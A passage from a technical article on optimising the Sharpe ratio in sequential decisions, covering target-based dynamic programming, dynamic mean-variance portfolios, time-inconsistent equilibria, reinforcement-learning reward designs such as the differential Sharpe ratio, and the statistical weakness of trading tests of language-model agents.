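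Unlike Dinkelbach's transform, this search can stop before it reaches the best plan. Suppose one gamble pays 0 or 2 with equal chances, giving a ratio of 1, and a second pays 1 or 5 with equal chances, giving a ratio of 1.5. The first gamble's target is 2. Its average squared distance from 2 is 2, while the second gamble's is 5, so a search that starts with the first gamble stays there.

### Planning with the reward so far

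The squared distance depends on the whole total, so the state has to include what the decision maker has already earned. A convenient way to do this is to record the gap g, which is the target minus the reward so far. Without discounting, the lowest expected squared distance from step t onwards is

Vₜ(s, g) = minₐ E[Vₜ₊₁(s′, g − r)]

where r is the reward at step t and s′ is the next state. After the last step, V is g².

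In the two-stage example, stage 1 pays 0 or 4. In stage 2, option A pays 0.5 or 1.5 and option B pays 1 or 5. The plan "always A" has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4.25, so its target is 3 + 4.25/3 = 4.42. The backward pass compares the stage 2 options by their average squared distance from this target.

| Reward so far | Gap | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.42 | 11.92 | **6.01** |
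| 4 | 0.42 | **0.59** | 10.67 |

The plan with the highest ratio, 2.26, is to choose B after a 0 and A after a 4. Its mean is 4 and its variance is 3.125, so the new target is 4.78. A second pass with this target gives the same plan, so the search ends.

B is the better option when the gap exceeds 2.94. The best response is therefore "always A" for targets below 2.94, the plan with the ratio of 2.26 for targets between 2.94 and 6.94, and "always B" for targets above 6.94. "Always B" has a target of 6.6, which is in the middle range, so a search that starts there also finds the best plan in one pass.

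Because the recursion uses only the gap, one backward pass over all possible gaps solves the problem for every target. The decision maker can then pick the target with the lowest V₀/c², which avoids stopping too early. An approximate target is enough. If the best ratio is 2.26, a target within 5% of the right one gives a plan whose ratio is at most 0.02 lower.

### The cost of the larger state

Adding the reward so far to the state can greatly increase the number of states. If rewards are whole numbers no larger than K in absolute value, the total after T steps lies between −KT and KT, so Mannor and Tsitsiklis bound the number of enlarged states by the original number times 2KT + 1. For a problem with 10 states, 12 monthly steps and rewards of up to 100, the bound is 24,010 states. Recording the rewards to one more decimal place multiplies the bound by almost ten. If the rewards have no common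 unit, the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

Computer scientists call such methods pseudo-polynomial because their running time is polynomial in the size of the rewards, not in the number of digits needed to write them. Mannor and Tsitsiklis gave a pseudo-polynomial algorithm based on linear programming. Its variables are the probabilities of being in each enlarged state and taking each action at each step, and the mean and mean square of the final total are linear in them. Solving one linear programme shows whether any policy reaches a given mean with variance no higher than a given limit.

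They could not find an exact algorithm of this kind for the problem with a cap on the variance and only a lower limit on the mean, so they offered approximations. The attainable pairs of mean and variance need not form a convex set, so a linear programme cannot search them directly. If the decision maker can randomise, the attainable pairs of mean and mean square do form a convex set, and the squared-target method needs only those pairs.

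The same enlarged state also works for the mean-variance objective, which is the mean minus k times the variance. The best plan then minimises the expected squared distance from m + 1/(2k) instead of m + v/m, and the two targets agree when k = m/(2v). *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* alternates between improving the plan and updating its mean, and proves that this search reaches a local optimum. The search reaches the global optimum if the next state and the reward are linear in the current state and action, and the sets of states and actions are convex. In tests on a portfolio problem, five starting guesses all led to the same answer. In an inventory problem, the search found only local optima.

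### Portfolios with a target

An investor's current wealth already records the gains so far, so the state needs no extra variable to track them. In *A Minimum Variance Result in Continuous Trading Portfolio Optimization* (1989), Richardson looked for the strategy with the lowest variance of final wealth for a required mean. For a given mean gain, the lowest variance gives the highest ratio, so this strategy reaches the maximum under continuous trading described earlier. Richardson found that it typically holds stock with high leverage. Zhitlukhin credits him with what was probably the first solution of a dynamic mean-variance portfolio problem.

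Li and Ng (2000), in *Optimal Dynamic Portfolio Selection*, solved the problem for investors who trade at fixed intervals. Their approach, known as the embedding method, places the mean-variance problem within a family of ordinary ones. Each member of the family maximises

E[θW − kW²]

where W is final wealth and θ is a number that varies across the family. This is an expected value, so dynamic programming can solve it. If a plan is the best for the mean-variance objective and has mean m, it is also the best for the member with θ = 1 + 2km. Completing the square shows that this member minimises the expected squared distance from θ/(2k), which is the target m + 1/(2k) again. Li and Ng had a formula for the best plan for every θ, so they could solve for the right θ directly.

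Suppose the riskless rate is zero and a fund's excess return D is independent from period to period, with a one-period ratio of S₁. An investor with a gap of g puts xg pounds into the fund, which changes the gap to g(1 − xD). The average squared gap is then g² × E[(1 − xD)²]. By the formula for a single plan, the best x reduces this to g²/(1 + S₁²), whatever the size of the gap. The same happens in every period, so over T periods the highest total-return ratio, S_T, satisfies

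1 + S_T² = (1 + S₁²)^T

With a yearly ratio of 0.40 and ten years of yearly trading, this gives 1.85, against 1.99 with continuous trading.

With several assets and a positive riskless rate r, Li and Ng's policy holds the following amounts in the risky assets:

(1 + r) × (discounted target − current wealth) × Σ⁻¹μ

Here μ is the vector of mean excess returns, Σ is the matrix of the average products of excess returns, and the investor discounts the target for final wealth at the riskless rate. If the distribution of returns stays the same over time, the mix of risky assets does too. Only the total amount invested in them changes, and it rises after losses.

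One of Li and Ng's examples has four periods, a riskless rate of 4% and three risky assets with expected returns of 16.2%, 24.6% and 22.8%. The best mix of the risky assets has a one-period Sharpe ratio of 1.21, so the highest ratio over four periods is 5.99. For an investor with a wealth of 1 and k = 2, the target is 10.4, and the policy starts with 26.5 in risky assets, of which 25.5 is borrowed. A more cautious investor would hold less in risky assets and get the same ratio.

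If a very good period takes wealth above the discounted target, the gap becomes negative and the policy is to sell the risky assets short. The investor then deliberately takes a position with an expected loss, as in the MDP examples with a sure loss. An investor who can set money aside would do better to remove the surplus and hold the rest in the riskless asset. Zhitlukhin's monotone ratio allows for this by treating any total above the target as equal to the target.

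Zhou and Li (2000), in *Continuous-Time Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, extended the embedding method to continuous trading. They used linear-quadratic control, which applies to systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, to derive the best combinations of mean and variance in closed form. Cui, Li and Li (2013), in *Unified Framework of Mean-Field Formulations for Optimal Multi-period Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, treated the mean of wealth as a separate variable instead of using embedding.

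Real investors often cannot borrow freely or sell short. *Dynamic Factor Model-Based Multiperiod Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection with Portfolio Constraints* (2025) covers portfolios with such limits when returns depend on the state of the market. The best policy is then piecewise linear in wealth. The investor still reacts to the gap, but the rule can differ above and below a threshold.

### Plans the investor will keep to

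All these policies are precommitted. An investor who solves the problem again partway through, with the same k, will want a different plan. In Li and Ng's example, the gap at the start is 9.22, measured in money at the final date. With three periods left, an investor with k = 2 who starts afresh always wants a gap of 3.74. Under the original plan the gap is then 3.74 on average, but larger after a bad first period and smaller after a good one. After a loss, the original plan therefore involves more risk than the investor now wants.

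The disagreement is about how much to stake. Whenever wealth is below the discounted target, the original plan still gives the highest possible ratio for future gains, because that ratio does not depend on how far wealth is below the target.

Basak and Chabakauri (2010), in *Dynamic mean-variance asset allocation*, derived the equilibrium policy for an investor who expects to re-optimise and plans accordingly. Their recursion uses the law of total variance. The value of a position today is the average of its value at the next date, minus k times the variance between branches, which is the variance of what the investor will then expect final wealth to be. Tomas Björk and Agatha Murgoci extended the approach to a general class of time-inconsistent problems.

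In the last period, an investor with a mean-variance objective chooses a stake that depends on k and the fund, but not on current wealth. That gain is then independent of earlier results, so the investor faces the same kind of problem in the period before, and so on back to the start. With constant opportunities, the equilibrium policy holds a fixed amount of money in the fund, after allowing for riskless interest. Its total gain is a sum of independent gains with the same mean and variance, so its ratio is exactly √T × S₁, as in the square-root rule.

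The table applies this to Li and Ng's example with k = 2. It also includes an investor who re-optimises every period without foreseeing that they will do so. Gains are in excess of the riskless return, for an initial wealth of 1.

| Investor | Mean gain | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | 8.97 | 1.50 | 5.99 |
| Equilibrium | 1.46 | 0.61 | 2.42 |
| Re-optimises without foresight | 8.97 | 4.95 | 1.81 |

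The equilibrium policy's ratio is about 60% below the highest. The investor without foresight has an even lower ratio, with the same mean as the precommitted plan but more than three times its standard deviation. This investor takes stakes that make sense only as part of a plan that cuts risk after gains and adds it after losses, but does not make those adjustments.

The example exaggerates the difference, because few investors can find a ratio of 1.21 per period. A more ordinary case is the earlier investor with £100 who wants an average of £130 after ten years from a fund with a mean excess return of 6% and a volatility of 15%. The riskless rate is zero. The equilibrium policy keeps £50 in the fund throughout.

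| Ten-year result | Precommitted | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 1.99 | 1.26 |
| Standard deviation | £15 | £24 |
| Chance of a loss | 3% | 10% |
| Chance of losing £100 or more | 1 in 580 | about 1 in 50 million |

The precommitted policy has the better ratio and loses money less often, but is much more likely to ruin the investor. Using it also assumes that the investor's judgement on the first day should take priority over later ones, and that the investor can stick to it. A trading program that runs for a year without intervention might meet the second condition, but a pension saver who can change funds at any time probably does not.

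The equilibrium policy assumes that the investor cannot commit to a plan and knows it, so each later judgement counts as much as the first. This lowers the ratio as measured at the start. Oddly, in the standard version a millionaire and a person of modest means with the same k hold the same number of pounds in shares. In 2014 Björk, Murgoci and Xun Yu Zhou addressed this by letting risk aversion fall as wealth rises.

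Work on equilibria mostly uses the mean-variance objective, because maximising the ratio leads to absurd choices in this setting. An investor who is already ahead and can choose again would move everything into the riskless asset, which makes the total gain certain and its ratio infinite. An investor who is behind would take the largest possible stake, because the ratio rises towards S₁ as the stake grows. In an MDP with fixed rewards, the ratio can still have an equilibrium policy, such as "always A" in the two-stage example.

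### Iterating towards an equilibrium

In an ordinary MDP, each round of policy iteration computes the value of the current policy, then improves the policy by choosing the best action in each state given those values. With time inconsistency, a round can make the policy worse. If the two-stage decision maker starts with the best plan and re-optimises stage 2, the ratio falls from 2.26 to 1.46, although the new policy is the equilibrium.

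Huang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency*, proved that policy iteration can still work in continuous time. They treat an equilibrium as the outcome of a game between a person's present and future selves. Their objective can include a nonlinear function of an expected value, as the variance requires, and adds a bonus for randomising between actions. The usual proof relies on steady improvement towards a known optimum, but here nobody knows beforehand whether an equilibrium exists. Huang and colleagues showed that successive value functions get closer together at an exponential rate, so these functions converge, and their limit gives an equilibrium policy.

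An earlier result by Dai and colleagues covered mean-variance portfolios, but only if the search began close enough to an equilibrium. The new theorem does not need a good starting guess, but it applies only when actions affect the state's average direction of movement and not its volatility. An investor who buys more shares changes both, so the theorem does not cover portfolio choice. The numerical examples of Huang and colleagues concern a worker's effort under an incentive contract and withdrawals from a retirement account.

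### Optimising the whole distribution

A more general use of the enlarged state is return distribution optimisation, which Pires and colleagues introduced in 2025. Their method stores the full probability distribution of later rewards for each state and each "stock", which is a starting amount plus the reward so far. It then chooses the action whose final outcome, the stock plus the later rewards, ranks highest by the chosen criterion. With discounting, the stock changes at each step by the rule

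new stock = (old stock + reward) / γ

which keeps it on the same scale as the rewards still to come.

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) proved in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that, with a known, finite number of steps, backward induction on these distributions is optimal for any criterion that passes the test about mixing gambles. The criterion no longer has to pass the other test of Marthe and colleagues, about adding a sure amount, because the stock already includes past rewards.

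The Sharpe ratio still fails the test about mixing. A has a higher ratio than B, but if each is mixed in equal proportions with a gamble that pays 4.5 or 5.5, the mixture with A has a ratio of 1.46 and the mixture with B has 2.26. The squared distance from a target c passes the test, so the method can handle the ratio by starting the stock at −c and minimising the average squared outcome.

For a class of risk measures that includes the mean-variance objective, Moghimi and colleagues solve for all starting stocks together and then search a grid for the best one. The same approach would work for the ratio if the final search minimised V₀/c².

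The original framework also requires that multiplying all outcomes by γ does not change their order. The mean-variance objective does not meet this requirement, because variance matters less when the stakes are smaller. Moghimi and colleagues remove the requirement by letting the policy depend on the time step, which also allows non-exponential discounting. The squared distance meets the original requirement, because scaling every outcome by γ scales the average squared outcome by γ².

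Adding the reward so far to the state does not remove time inconsistency. For a mean-variance objective on the reward at the final stage, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2025) therefore defined the state as the probability distribution over all the situations the process could be in. The Bellman principle holds for this larger problem, and its solution is time-consistent. But *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* describes the computation as intractable, because the state is continuous and high-dimensional.

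## Learning to maximise the ratio from data, from 1998

The planning methods for per-period rewards and for totals both need the probabilities of rewards and next states. Investors do not know these probabilities, but they have records of past returns. Reinforcement learning programs, called agents, can learn a policy from such records.

An agent can learn the mean J and mean square M of a fixed policy's total reward by turning Sobel's recursions into running updates. The recursions average over all possible next states, but the agent uses only the one that occurred and moves its estimates a small step towards the result. In Sobel's example, the true values for always waiting are J = 3.33 and M = 25. Suppose the agent estimates them as 3 and 20 and uses a step size of 0.1. If the process stays in state 3, the estimates fall to 2.85 and 18.5. If it moves to state 1, they rise to 3.7 and 28.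 *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* proves that updates of this kind converge for undiscounted totals, even when the agent approximates J and M by weighted sums of a few features of the state.

This only evaluates a policy. Sobel's counterexample showed that J and M are not enough to improve the policy state by state, so most agents that maximise the ratio adjust the policy directly.

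### A reward for each return

In 1998, Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, trained trading systems to maximise the Sharpe ratio of their own returns. A system that learns as it trades needs to know after each period whether the latest return helped, but the ratio depends on the whole record. They solved this with running averages of the return R and its square:

Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ + η(Rₜ − Aₜ₋₁)

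Bₜ = Bₜ₋₁ + η(Rₜ² − Bₜ₋₁)

Here η is a small number that sets how quickly old returns lose weight. If η is 0.01, a return from 69 periods ago counts half as much as the latest one. The running variance is V = B − A², and the running ratio is A/√V.

To find how much one return changes the ratio, write ΔA for Rₜ − Aₜ₋₁ and ΔB for Rₜ² − Bₜ₋₁. When η is small, the new return changes A by ηΔA and V by about η(ΔB − 2AΔA). Differentiating A/√V with respect to η then gives

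D = ΔA/√V − A(ΔB − 2AΔA) / (2V^(3/2))

and, since V + A² = B, this simplifies to

D = (BΔA − ½AΔB) / V^(3/2)

with A, B and V taken from the previous period. This is the differential Sharpe ratio. The running ratio rises by about ηD, so the agent can treat D as its reward for the period.

Suppose a fund's returns have a running average of 1% a month and a standard deviation of 4%, so the monthly ratio is 0.25. With returns measured in per cent, the running average A is 1, the variance V is 16, and the running average of squared returns B is 17.

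| Return this month | −3% | 1% | 5% | 17% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward D | −1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 2.13 | 1.63 |

With η at 0.01, a return of 5% raises the ratio from 0.25 to about 0.26. A return equal to the 1% average gives a small positive reward because it reduces the spread. The reward is highest for a return of B/A, here 17%, so a return of 25% gives a smaller reward. B/A is the mean square divided by the mean, the same target as in the previous section but applied to single returns instead of totals. D is minus the squared distance between the return and this target, up to a positive factor and a constant.

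The averages combine single-period returns, so D tracks the per-period ratio, with more weight on recent periods. D therefore barely distinguishes between the first section's Trend and Rebound funds.

### A test on American shares

Moody and Saffell's trading program held one of three positions in a share index: long, which profits when the index rises, short, which profits when it falls, or neutral. Its parameters determined each position from market data and the previous position, which was included because changing position costs money. After each return, the program calculated how a small change in each parameter would have altered the last two positions, and through them the return and D. It then moved the parameters in the direction that raised D. Moody and Saffell called this method recurrent reinforcement learning and compared it with Q-learning, which estimates the discounted future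 reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate.

The test used monthly data on the S&P 500 index and three-month Treasury bills, with 84 economic and financial series as inputs. The years 1950 to 1969 served only for training, and the test ran from 1970 to 1994. For each test year, the program retrained on the previous 20 years. Each trade cost 0.5%. A majority vote of separately trained systems, 30 for the recurrent method and 10 for Q-learning, decided each position.

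| Strategy, 1970 to 1994 | Yearly Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Buy and hold the index | 0.34 |
| Q-learning | 0.63 |
| Recurrent reinforcement learning | 0.83 |

Both trained trading systems bet against shares during the 1974 oil shock and the 1987 crash. The Q-learning system changed position much more often, which may explain its lower Sharpe ratio.

The test's strengths are that it includes trading costs, covers 25 years and trains only on data from before each test year. But by Lo's formula, a yearly ratio estimated from 25 years of monthly returns has a standard error of about 0.20. The best trader's lead of 0.49 over buying and holding is about 1.7 standard errors of the difference if the two sets of returns are uncorrelated, and more if they are positively correlated. Moody and Saffell describe the leads as statistically significant, but their confidence intervals come from repeated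 training on the same 25 years, so they leave out the uncertainty from having only one 25-year market history.

The differential Sharpe ratio became the usual baseline for later work, which often cites Moody and Saffell's longer 2001 article, *Learning to trade via direct reinforcement*.

### Following the gradient of a total

Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, showed how to learn a policy with a high total-return ratio. Their policy chooses actions at random, with probabilities that depend smoothly on a list of parameters θ. If a run's total has mean J and variance V, the gradient of the ratio, which is the direction in θ that raises it fastest, is

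(1/√V) × (∇J − (J/2V) ∇V)

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to θ.

The agent can estimate both gradients without knowing the transition probabilities. The probability of a run is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on θ. Let z be the gradient of that sum, which points towards parameters that make the run's actions more likely. If R is the run's total reward, then

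∇J = E[R z]

∇V = E[R² z] − 2J∇J

Runs with high totals therefore pull the policy towards their own actions. Substituting these into the gradient of the ratio gives each run's z a weight of

(MR − ½JR²) / V^(3/2)

where M = V + J² is the mean square. Apart from a constant, this is the differential Sharpe ratio with the total of a run in place of the return of one period. Again the weight is highest at the target, M/J, and falls for totals above it.

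The weight contains J and V, which the agent does not know. One run cannot give an unbiased estimate of a product such as J∇J, just as one observation cannot give a variance. Tamar and colleagues solved this with two learning speeds. After each run, the agent updates running estimates of J and V with a step size α, and the policy with a smaller step size β. The ratio β/α must shrink towards zero. For example, after k runs α could be 1/k^0.6 and β could be 1/k, which gives 0.004 and 0.0001 after 10,000 runs. The policy then changes slowly enough for the estimates of J and V to keep up with it.

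They proved that a method of this type converges to a local optimum when the goal is a high mean with a penalty for excess variance, and state that essentially the same proof works for the ratio. A local optimum is the most one could expect, because Mannor and Tsitsiklis had shown that related problems are NP-hard even when the probabilities are known.

A local optimum can be far from the best policy, as in a choice between the two gambles from the previous section, one paying 0 or 2 and the other 1 or 5. If p is the probability of choosing the second gamble, the ratio is 1 when p is 0 and 1.5 when p is 1, but it falls to 0.93 when p is 0.14. An agent that starts with p above 0.14 finds the best policy, but one that starts below 0.14 reduces p to zero, even though the second gamble is better.

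The agent also still needs the reward so far in its state to find the best plan in problems like the earlier two-stage example.

### A very cautious portfolio

Tamar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated portfolio with two assets. One paid fixed interest, and the agent could sell it at any time. The other paid an interest rate that switched at random between a high and a low value, could not be sold for several periods and sometimes defaulted. At each step the agent chose whether to invest a fixed fraction of the money in the second asset.

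They trained it with three goals. Maximising the mean total produced a risky policy with high gains, and adding a cap on the variance produced a safer one with lower gains. Maximising the Sharpe ratio produced a policy that almost never bought the risky asset. They called for more research into this and suggested that another risk measure might be more prudent.

The result probably arose because the reward, the logarithm of the portfolio's return, included the interest on the liquid asset. Suppose that holding the liquid asset earns a certain reward of 10 over a run. A nearly riskless policy with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a ratio of 20, while a riskier one with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 5 has a ratio of 3. The Sharpe ratio requires subtracting the certain 10 first, which changes the ratios to 0 and 1. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using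 excess rewards than against the ratio.

*Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs* (2014) gives a similar update for the per-period ratio. It uses the long-run mean and variance of single-step rewards instead of the mean and variance of the total reward.

### Rewarding the exact change in the ratio

The differential Sharpe ratio is an approximation that gives more weight to recent returns. Nägele and colleagues replaced it with the exact change in the Sharpe ratio of the run's returns so far, weighting every period equally.

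Suppose a run's first two returns are 2 and 4. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 1, so the ratio is 3. If the third return is 3, the ratio rises to 3.67 and the agent receives a reward of 0.67. If the third return is 9, the ratio falls to 1.70 and the reward is −1.30. The agent gets less for the larger gain, for the same reason as before. (A single return has no spread and so no ratio, which means that the calculation needs some convention for the first step.)

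Because these changes add up to the final ratio, an agent that maximises their expected sum also maximises the expected within-path ratio. Nägele and colleagues proved the same result for any function of a run's rewards. Any standard learning algorithm therefore works unchanged and keeps its guarantees. The method needs the running figures it adds to the state. In a two-step test where the goal was a high minimum reward, the best policy reacted to the first reward and scored −0.15, while an earlier method without these figures scored −0.5.

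They also trained agents to divide money each day among the 11 sector indices of the S&P 500, using data from 2006 to 2021. They trained five agents on five years of data, each with a different random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices), picked the one that did best in the following year, and tested it in the year after that. They repeated this for ten periods, moving forward a year each time.

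| Average Sharpe ratio | Exact ratio | Differential ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Training years | 13.33 ± 1.14 | 10.51 ± 1.65 |
| Year used to pick the agent | 1.35 ± 0.15 | 1.43 ± 0.18 |
| Test year | 0.51 ± 0.09 | 0.53 ± 0.26 |

The exact reward worked as designed in training, but its advantage disappeared on new data. Nägele and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which an agent learns chance patterns in the training years that do not recur. A ratio of 13 in training and 0.5 in testing is strong evidence of overfitting. The drop from the middle row to the last one also reflects selection, because an agent picked for doing well in one year probably had good luck that year. Nägele and colleagues expect the exact reward to do better if researchers can reduce overfitting, for example with realistic market simulators, but the experiment does not test this.

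### Carrying statistics backwards

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, avoid adding anything to the state. Where Nägele and colleagues record the rewards already received, Tang and colleagues summarise the rewards still to come. For each state they store three numbers: the count n of later rewards, their sum s and the sum of their squares q. After the last step all three are zero. Moving back past a reward r changes them by the rule

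(n, s, q) → (n + 1, s + r, q + r²)

The ratio comes only at the end, from the mean s/n and the variance q/n − (s/n)².

For the returns 2, 4 and 3, the backward pass starts with the 3 and gives (1, 3, 9), then (2, 7, 25), then (3, 9, 29). The mean is 3, the variance is 0.67 and the ratio is 3.67, matching the forward calculation. If the policy is fixed and nothing is random, the method computes the ratio exactly, because the three numbers for a list depend only on its first reward and the three numbers for the rest of the list.

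The same idea covers other summaries of a run, such as its largest reward or its range, but not the median.

Improving the policy is harder. Tang and colleagues extend the Bellman recursion by choosing, in each state, the action whose three numbers give the highest ratio. But their theorem assumes that one policy is at least as good as every other from every state, and such a policy may not exist for the Sharpe ratio. For example, a run might start with a reward of 5 and then offer a choice between two rewards of 1 and 2 or two rewards of 3 and 7. Measured from the start of the run, 3 and 7 give the higher ratio, but measured from the point of choice, 1 and 2 do.

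| Rewards after the choice | Ratio from the choice onwards | Ratio of the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | **3.00** | 1.57 |
| 3, 7 | 2.50 | **3.06** |

The backward method picks 1 and 2, which gives the whole run about half the best ratio. If the run had started with a reward of 1 instead of 5, that choice would have been right, with a ratio of 2.83 against 1.47. As in the freelancer's problem, the best choice depends on past rewards, but the three numbers describe only future ones. The method may still find good policies in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

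### What to average when outcomes are random

When rewards are random, the result also depends on whether they are averaged before or after taking the ratio. Tang and colleagues distinguish the ratio of the average rewards from the average of the ratios, and note that their algorithm in effect optimises the first when the policy is random. The Trend and Rebound funds from the first section show how much the choice matters. Trend pays 1 then 2, or 6 then 7, and Rebound pays 1 then 6, or 7 then 2.

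| Calculation | Trend | Rebound |
|---|---|---|
| Average each period's reward over runs, then take the ratio | 8.00 | no limit |
| Average n, s and q over runs, then take the ratio (per-period) | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| Take the ratio within each run, then average (within-path) | 8.00 | 1.60 |
| Divide the mean total by the standard deviation of totals (total-return) | 1.60 | 8.00 |

Rebound pays 4 on average in both periods, so its average rewards have no spread, and the calculation treats a risky fund as riskless. Learning the whole distribution of n, s and q, as Tang and colleagues suggest, would avoid this and give the within-path ratio.

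None of the first three calculations gives the total-return ratio. For rewards of 1 then 6, q is 1 + 36 = 37, while Sobel's recursion uses the square of the total, which is 49. The difference is twice the product of the two rewards, and this product shows whether a good period tends to follow a bad one.

The distinction matters less in a backtest, a simulation of trading on past prices. The market's returns are the same in every run, so only the agent's own choices are random. But because the history is fixed, the agent can also learn details specific to it.

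### Five seeds and ten years

Tang and colleagues ran their method on the same portfolio problem, with test years from 2012 to 2021. They compared it with the reward of Nägele and colleagues and with the differential Sharpe ratio.

| Method | Sharpe ratio in the test years |
|---|---|
| Recursive aggregation | 1.12 ± 0.92 |
| Exact change in the ratio | 0.48 ± 0.79 |
| Differential Sharpe ratio | 0.29 ± 1.22 |

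The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across five seeds. Dividing them by √5 gives standard errors of 0.41, 0.35 and 0.55 for the three averages. The average for recursive aggregation is 0.64 higher than for the exact reward (standard error 0.54) and 0.83 higher than for the differential ratio (standard error 0.68). Both differences are about 1.2 standard errors, less than the 2.3 a researcher would usually want with five seeds per method. The results favour the new method but are compatible with no difference.

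More seeds would narrow these ranges but would not settle the question, because all the seeds trade through the same ten years. By Lo's formula, even a perfectly consistent agent's yearly ratio has a standard error of about 0.32 over ten years. American shares also did very well in that decade, so an agent that stayed invested throughout would have had a high ratio too, but the comparison doesn't include one. Results also vary between implementations. The differential ratio scored 0.53 in the tests by Nägele and colleagues and 0.29 here.

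Tang and colleagues also report that their method had the best or a highly competitive ratio in eight of the ten test years. This is some evidence of consistency, but "highly competitive" is a loose standard.

### Trading agents built on language models

Since 2025, many researchers have tested trading agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Most of these agents read prices and news and then propose trades. Researchers use the Sharpe ratio to score them, but the agents do not learn to maximise it.

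*When Agents Trade* (2025) reports live results for four agents, each running on five language models, from 1 August to 30 September 2025. The agents traded two shares, Tesla and BioMarin, and two cryptocurrencies, Bitcoin and Ether. American stock markets were open for 42 days in that period, a sixth of a trading year, so an annualised Sharpe ratio for the shares has a standard error of about 2.4. An agent with a true ratio of zero would show a ratio above 2.4 or below −2.4 about one time in three. It would take about four years of trading to separate a true ratio of 1 from zero by two standard errors.

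The scoring formula also distorts the ratio by making gains count for more than equal losses. It compounds the return over the trial to a full year and divides by the yearly volatility, with a riskless rate of zero. A gain of 10% in 42 days becomes 77% a year, and a loss of 10% becomes −47%. With a volatility of 40%, the ratios are 1.9 and −1.2, while multiplying the return by six instead of compounding it would give 1.5 and −1.5.

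*LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran agents built on 21 language models for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. A yearly Sharpe ratio estimated from 50 days has a standard error of about 2.2. If all 21 agents had a true ratio of zero and independent returns, the highest measured ratio would be about 4 on average. The actual figure would be lower because the agents trade in the same markets at the same time, but a top rank is still weak evidence of skill.

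Language models also add randomness. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) found that two runs of the same model that differed only in the seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The agents bought the shares with the most positive news, but earned as much when Wang removed the headlines. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) objects to live trials because nobody can rerun the same weeks and a single run is statistically unreliable.

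Backtests can cover longer periods, but a language model's training data may describe those years, in which case it would be trading with knowledge of the future. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (2026) audited 91 papers on trading with language models, of which 75 included a trading test. The median test covered 12 months, which implies a standard error of about 1 for a yearly Sharpe ratio. A quarter covered six months or less, which implies a standard error of at least 1.4. Of the 75 papers, 51% deducted no trading costs. In 51 papers the test period was not known to come after the model's training data ended, and 98% of those used none of the three safeguards the audit looked for. Only five papers deducted costs, controlled for such leaks and reported how many trials they had run.

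Costs can lower every agent's ratio and also change which agent ranks first. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) varied the assumptions about when and how fully orders are filled, and found that the rankings changed. They changed most in a short, volatile experiment with only two assets, which resembles many of the live trials.

Larger studies of agents in actual use are now appearing. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (T.J., 2026) followed between 500 and 599 agents that traded cryptocurrency contracts from June to August 2026. As a group, they lost money and did worse than a matched sample of ordinary traders. Several leading language models, given the same 416 recorded situations, made decisions of statistically indistinguishable quality.
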